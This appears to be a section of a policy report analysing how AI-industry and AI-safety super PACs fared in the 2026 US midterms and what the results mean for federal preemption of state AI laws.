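A candidate's party predicted the result much better than the type of AI group backing them. Public First backed Republicans Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida, who all lost. Its only Republican winner was Pete Ricketts, the Nebraska senator. In Florida the two networks backed opposing candidates, and the Democrat, supported by Leading the Future, won. The comparison is rough because some seats were not competitive, such as Scott Wiener's safely Democratic one in San Francisco. It also cannot rule out that voters disliked all AI money, whichever network it came from.

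Tomorrow Together and the Guardrails Alliance, two groups that set out to punish allies of the AI industry, opposed ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost. Gage gives the groups' record as 11 for 11, counting Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Gage also warns that most of the targets were Republicans in a very Democratic year, which makes it hard to separate the groups' effect from the national swing.

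One of the ten was a Democrat, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, whom Leading the Future's network had endorsed. A swing to Democrats can't explain his loss in such a heavily Democratic district, so it may be the best evidence that opposition to AI money caused a candidate to lose. However, Gomez had been vulnerable for years. In 2022 he beat another Democrat, David Kim, by less than three points.

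A fairly small backlash could also have decided Graham's race. She would have won if about 2.2% of voters had switched to her from Annie Andrews. If South Carolina voters were like those in NBC's national poll, that would be about one in 25 of the people who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. But no published poll shows how many people voted against Graham because of AI, or how many of them would otherwise have supported her.

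### Too few races, and not chosen at random

The network backed only four Republicans in competitive races, too few to measure a persuasive effect or a backlash. Suppose the result in each seat typically differs by five points from what the national swing would predict. The average of four seats would then be off by about 2.5 points by chance, and an effect smaller than about five points would be hard to detect. Detecting a one-point effect, which is large for advertising, would require about 100 races. The network spent money on only about 50 candidates, most of them in safe seats.

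The network also chose its candidates for reasons related to their chances of winning. It usually picked favourites, which makes its spending look effective. In South Carolina it spent most of its money after the race had become close, which makes the spending look useless or even harmful. Its opponents were selective too, since they had more reason to attack a candidate who already seemed beatable. Comparing candidates who received AI money with those who did not would therefore be misleading even with many more races.

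The television-market method could help in South Carolina, where some counties get their stations from Charlotte, Augusta or Savannah. A researcher could check whether Graham did better in counties that saw more of the network's ads than in neighbouring ones that saw fewer. But Andrews and her allies advertised in the same markets, and news about the AI money reached the whole state, so this comparison would miss much of any backlash.

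## How did the network and its rivals read the result, and what has followed?

The network said little about its November results and looked ahead to the next presidential election. Public First claimed a victory over the whole industry, and commentators in both parties drew lessons for 2028. None of the network's main donors appears to have announced new money since the vote. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, so any federal law on AI will need their support.

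### The network's statement

The network told Politico, in a statement that Gage quotes, that "2028 will show who actually cares." It may have meant that its rivals' donors would lose interest, or that voters had not really cared about AI in 2026. The network made no claim about particular races in the statement.

This was a change from the spring, when the network publicized its wins. Fox News reported in April that it had claimed victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, though this overstated its record in Illinois, where Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. By November, about nine in ten of its candidates had won, and the crypto super PAC Fairshake publicized a similar figure for its own candidates. The morning after the election, White warned readers to expect "a very different story out of the industry", but the AI network does not seem to have published a win rate. Doing so would have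 invited questions about Darline Graham. Josh Vlasto had been just as restrained in June, after Alex Bores lost.

### What Public First and others claimed

Stan reported that Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That fairly describes the effect on preemption's prospects, although AI money on either side had little to do with the size of the Democratic majority. It is less accurate about the network's candidates, most of whom are going to Congress.

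Brad Carson, Public First's co-founder, said, "We showed our might." The best evidence for this is Colorado's 8th District, where White found that the group spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican incumbent who lost to Manny Rutinel. But Republicans in competitive seats were in trouble anyway in 2026. Four of the five Republicans whom Public First supported in the main November contests lost, and so did Bores, the candidate it spent the most on. The Republican losses matter because Public First wants both parties to support AI safeguards. Gage concludes that its bet on Republicans "did not pay off this year".

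The Guardrails Alliance, which opposed candidates friendly to the industry, told TechCrunch that its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic". All five of its general-election targets lost, though four were Republicans in a terrible year for the party.

Some independent accounts also need correcting. Gage's guide says the network lost every competitive general-election race it entered, but it also lists Jared Moskowitz's five-point win in Florida as an exception to the network's run of safe-seat victories. The first claim is right only if Moskowitz's seat does not count as competitive.

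In These Times' *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article by two organisers at the progressive group Make the Road Action, argues more broadly that candidates won by rejecting technology companies' money. It notes that about half the incumbents who took money from Palantir lost. That loss rate is high even for 2026, but donors often give to incumbents who are already in danger. The article also says that the network pulled back weeks before the vote because it feared its support would hurt candidates. The network spent little in most races, but three quarters of its money for Graham came after 8 October. The article misidentifies who runs the network, naming Joe Lonsdale, whose firm was a minor donor, and Greg Brockman, whom it wrongly calls OpenAI's chief executive.

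In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Sean Spicer, President Trump's first White House press secretary, urged Republicans to win the issue back before 2028 by writing Trump's AI accord into law (Spicer, 2026). The advice is awkward for the network because it treats AI safety as an issue Republicans should compete on, while the network has mostly presented state safety laws to them as a burden on business.

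The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) was more cautious in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, writing that AI did not seem to have decided how people voted outside some local races and ballot measures, though the election would determine what happened to AI. This account fits the results better than any of the claims of victory.

### Donors and plans for 2028

The only plan the network is known to have announced since November is a "multi-cycle effort." It has not said how much it will spend, which races it will enter, or whether Vlasto and Zac Moffatt will stay in charge. It still has more than $20 million, enough to start early in the 2028 primaries but well short of what it spent in 2026.

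Its donors have said even less. According to Stan, Brockman had already told OpenAI staff that there were no plans for the couple's second $25 million, using the phrase "so much of a distraction". Nothing since suggests a change of mind. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz do not appear to have made a new pledge either. Silence a month after an election is not unusual, and the network raised its first large gifts more than a year before the midterms. The super PACs' year-end reports, due at the end of January 2027, will be the first to show any money that arrived in December.

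The investors who fund groups like Leading the Future also suffered losses. Smith describes a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the midterms. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans on new data centres could affect about 45% of the capacity planned in the United States, and expects new Democratic governors in Georgia and Texas to restrict construction further. The losses could make donors more cautious or persuade them to spend more on politics. Disputes over data centres also make state governments more important to the industry, because most depend largely on local zoning and state electricity rules and would not be settled by a federal law on AI models.

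### The network's members in the new Congress

At least 27 people the network spent money to elect should sit in the new Congress, assuming all its candidates in safe seats won. The number is probably higher, because the network added candidates late in the campaign. The network spent on about 50 people in all, including Bores, Lindsey Graham and five candidates who lost, so the number cannot be much above 43.

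| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| New senators, all Republicans | Kurt Alme, Andy Barr, Harriet Hageman, Kevin Hern, Julia Letlow, Barry Moore |
| New House Republicans | Houston Gaines, Chris Gober, Jim Kingston, Chris McGowan, Amanda McKinney, Tom Sell, Jessica Steinmann, Jace Yarbrough |
| Returning House Republicans | Clay Fuller, Jay Obernolte |
| House Democrats arriving or coming back after time away | Melissa Bean, Dan Koh, Ben McAdams |
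| Returning House Democrats | Yvette Clarke, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez, Joseph Morelle, Jared Moskowitz, Jimmy Panetta, Greg Stanton, Ritchie Torres |

The parties normally settle committee seats around the start of a new Congress, so most of the newcomers' assignments were not known in early December. Among the returning members, Clarke, Menendez and Obernolte sat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee in the outgoing Congress. That committee handles much of the technology legislation. If they keep those seats, Clarke and Menendez will move from the committee's minority to its majority. Obernolte will lose his chairmanship of a House subcommittee on research and technology, because the majority party takes all the chairs.

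These members may not vote together. Moffatt said they support a "national regulatory framework", which could describe almost any federal law. Obernolte has gone furthest by co-writing the June draft that would suspend state laws. Hoyle, Menendez and Torres have said that AI needs regulation. Most of the newcomers have no voting record on AI in Congress.

The other side has gained members too. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026), published on election day, listed candidates who could form a bloc in favour of stronger safeguards, and at least three of them won. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, wants a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Rutinel sponsored what Curi calls the country's first comprehensive AI bill, and Scott Wiener wrote AI transparency legislation in California.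 Micah Lasher, who co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, won the nomination for a safe seat. To support preemption, members who worked on state AI bills would have to vote to override laws of the same kind.

### What is left of preemption?

By early December Congress had still not overridden any state's AI law, though Republicans had tried repeatedly while they controlled both chambers. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) described one attempt in November 2025, which failed like the one before it. The Obernolte–Trahan draft, called the Great American AI Act, followed seven months later. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that the 269-page bill would freeze state laws and require audits of the largest developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, although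 one of the two members who wrote it was a Democrat.

It was one of many proposals. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September. Any that do not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January will expire. Republicans keep their majorities until then, but they need Democratic votes to pass most bills in the Senate, and Democrats have little reason to compromise when they will soon have more power.

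The new party split in the House makes preemption without strong federal rules very unlikely. Democrats won at least 257 seats, leaving Republicans with no more than 178. Supporters would need 218 signatures to force a vote over the Democratic leadership's objections, so at least 40 Democrats would have to join every Republican. The table above lists 11 House Democrats, which would be far too few even if all of them sided with the network on this question, and that is doubtful.

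The network is better placed to help stop a bill than to pass one. Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 they need for most bills in the Senate, and the network helped six of the 44 Republicans who will serve there. If Trump vetoed a bill, Democrats would need about 33 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

Each party can therefore block the other, which leaves room for a bargain. Democrats could offer limited preemption in return for binding federal safeguards. Trump has already tried to override state laws by executive order and would presumably want something similar in a statute. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation is now "much more likely". Smith also thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight, without ending the patchwork of state laws.

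The network might accept such a deal. The "strong and smart guardrails" that Vlasto mentioned to Axios in June are vague enough that it could call a fairly strict law a success if the law overrode the states. But the network spent most of 2026 helping candidates who promised fewer rules, and its donors may disagree about how much regulation to accept in exchange.

### Does the network still have leverage?

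The network modeled itself on Fairshake, whose threat to spend against candidates had seemed to work. In 2024, The Argument reported, Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against Katie Porter and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman, and all three lost. The Argument said this probably made other candidates "extremely hesitant" to propose rules for crypto. Fairshake encouraged that hesitation by taking credit for Brown's defeat: "Thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate."

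Brown is going back, although the crypto industry spent $64 million to prevent it. White argues that much of these super PACs' leverage came from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, which is now "significantly diminished". White's evidence is mostly about crypto, but the argument may apply even more to the AI network, which never had a record of defeating its opponents. It seriously attacked only Bores, and he lost to another supporter of the same law. A senator in a competitive state who watched Graham lose would have little reason to fear the network and might prefer its opposition.

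For a member in a safe seat, the main danger is a primary. The network did much better in primaries, so its November losses do not weaken that threat much. But the threat depends on the network being willing to oppose sitting members of Congress, and in 2026 it supported many incumbents and seriously attacked none.

The network may gain more from members' gratitude than from their fear. In January 2026 Moffatt and Vlasto promised that candidates who "grasp the stakes" could expect help with their message, according to NOTUS. Seventeen of the 27 members in the table are new to their chamber or returning after time away, and several won open primaries in which the network was one of the largest spenders. New members with few settled views on AI may be more willing to take calls and read draft amendments from a group that helped them and could help again. Such access would be hard for outsiders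 to see, and it would matter most in committee, where a few members can change a bill's wording before the public notices.

The same members can now get help from Public First. Carson told NOTUS that the group wanted candidates to stop fearing that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep" if they questioned AI. Its spending in support of Bores was an early example of this help, though he lost. If its donors keep giving, a member who votes against preemption in 2027 can expect some protection in the 2028 primary.
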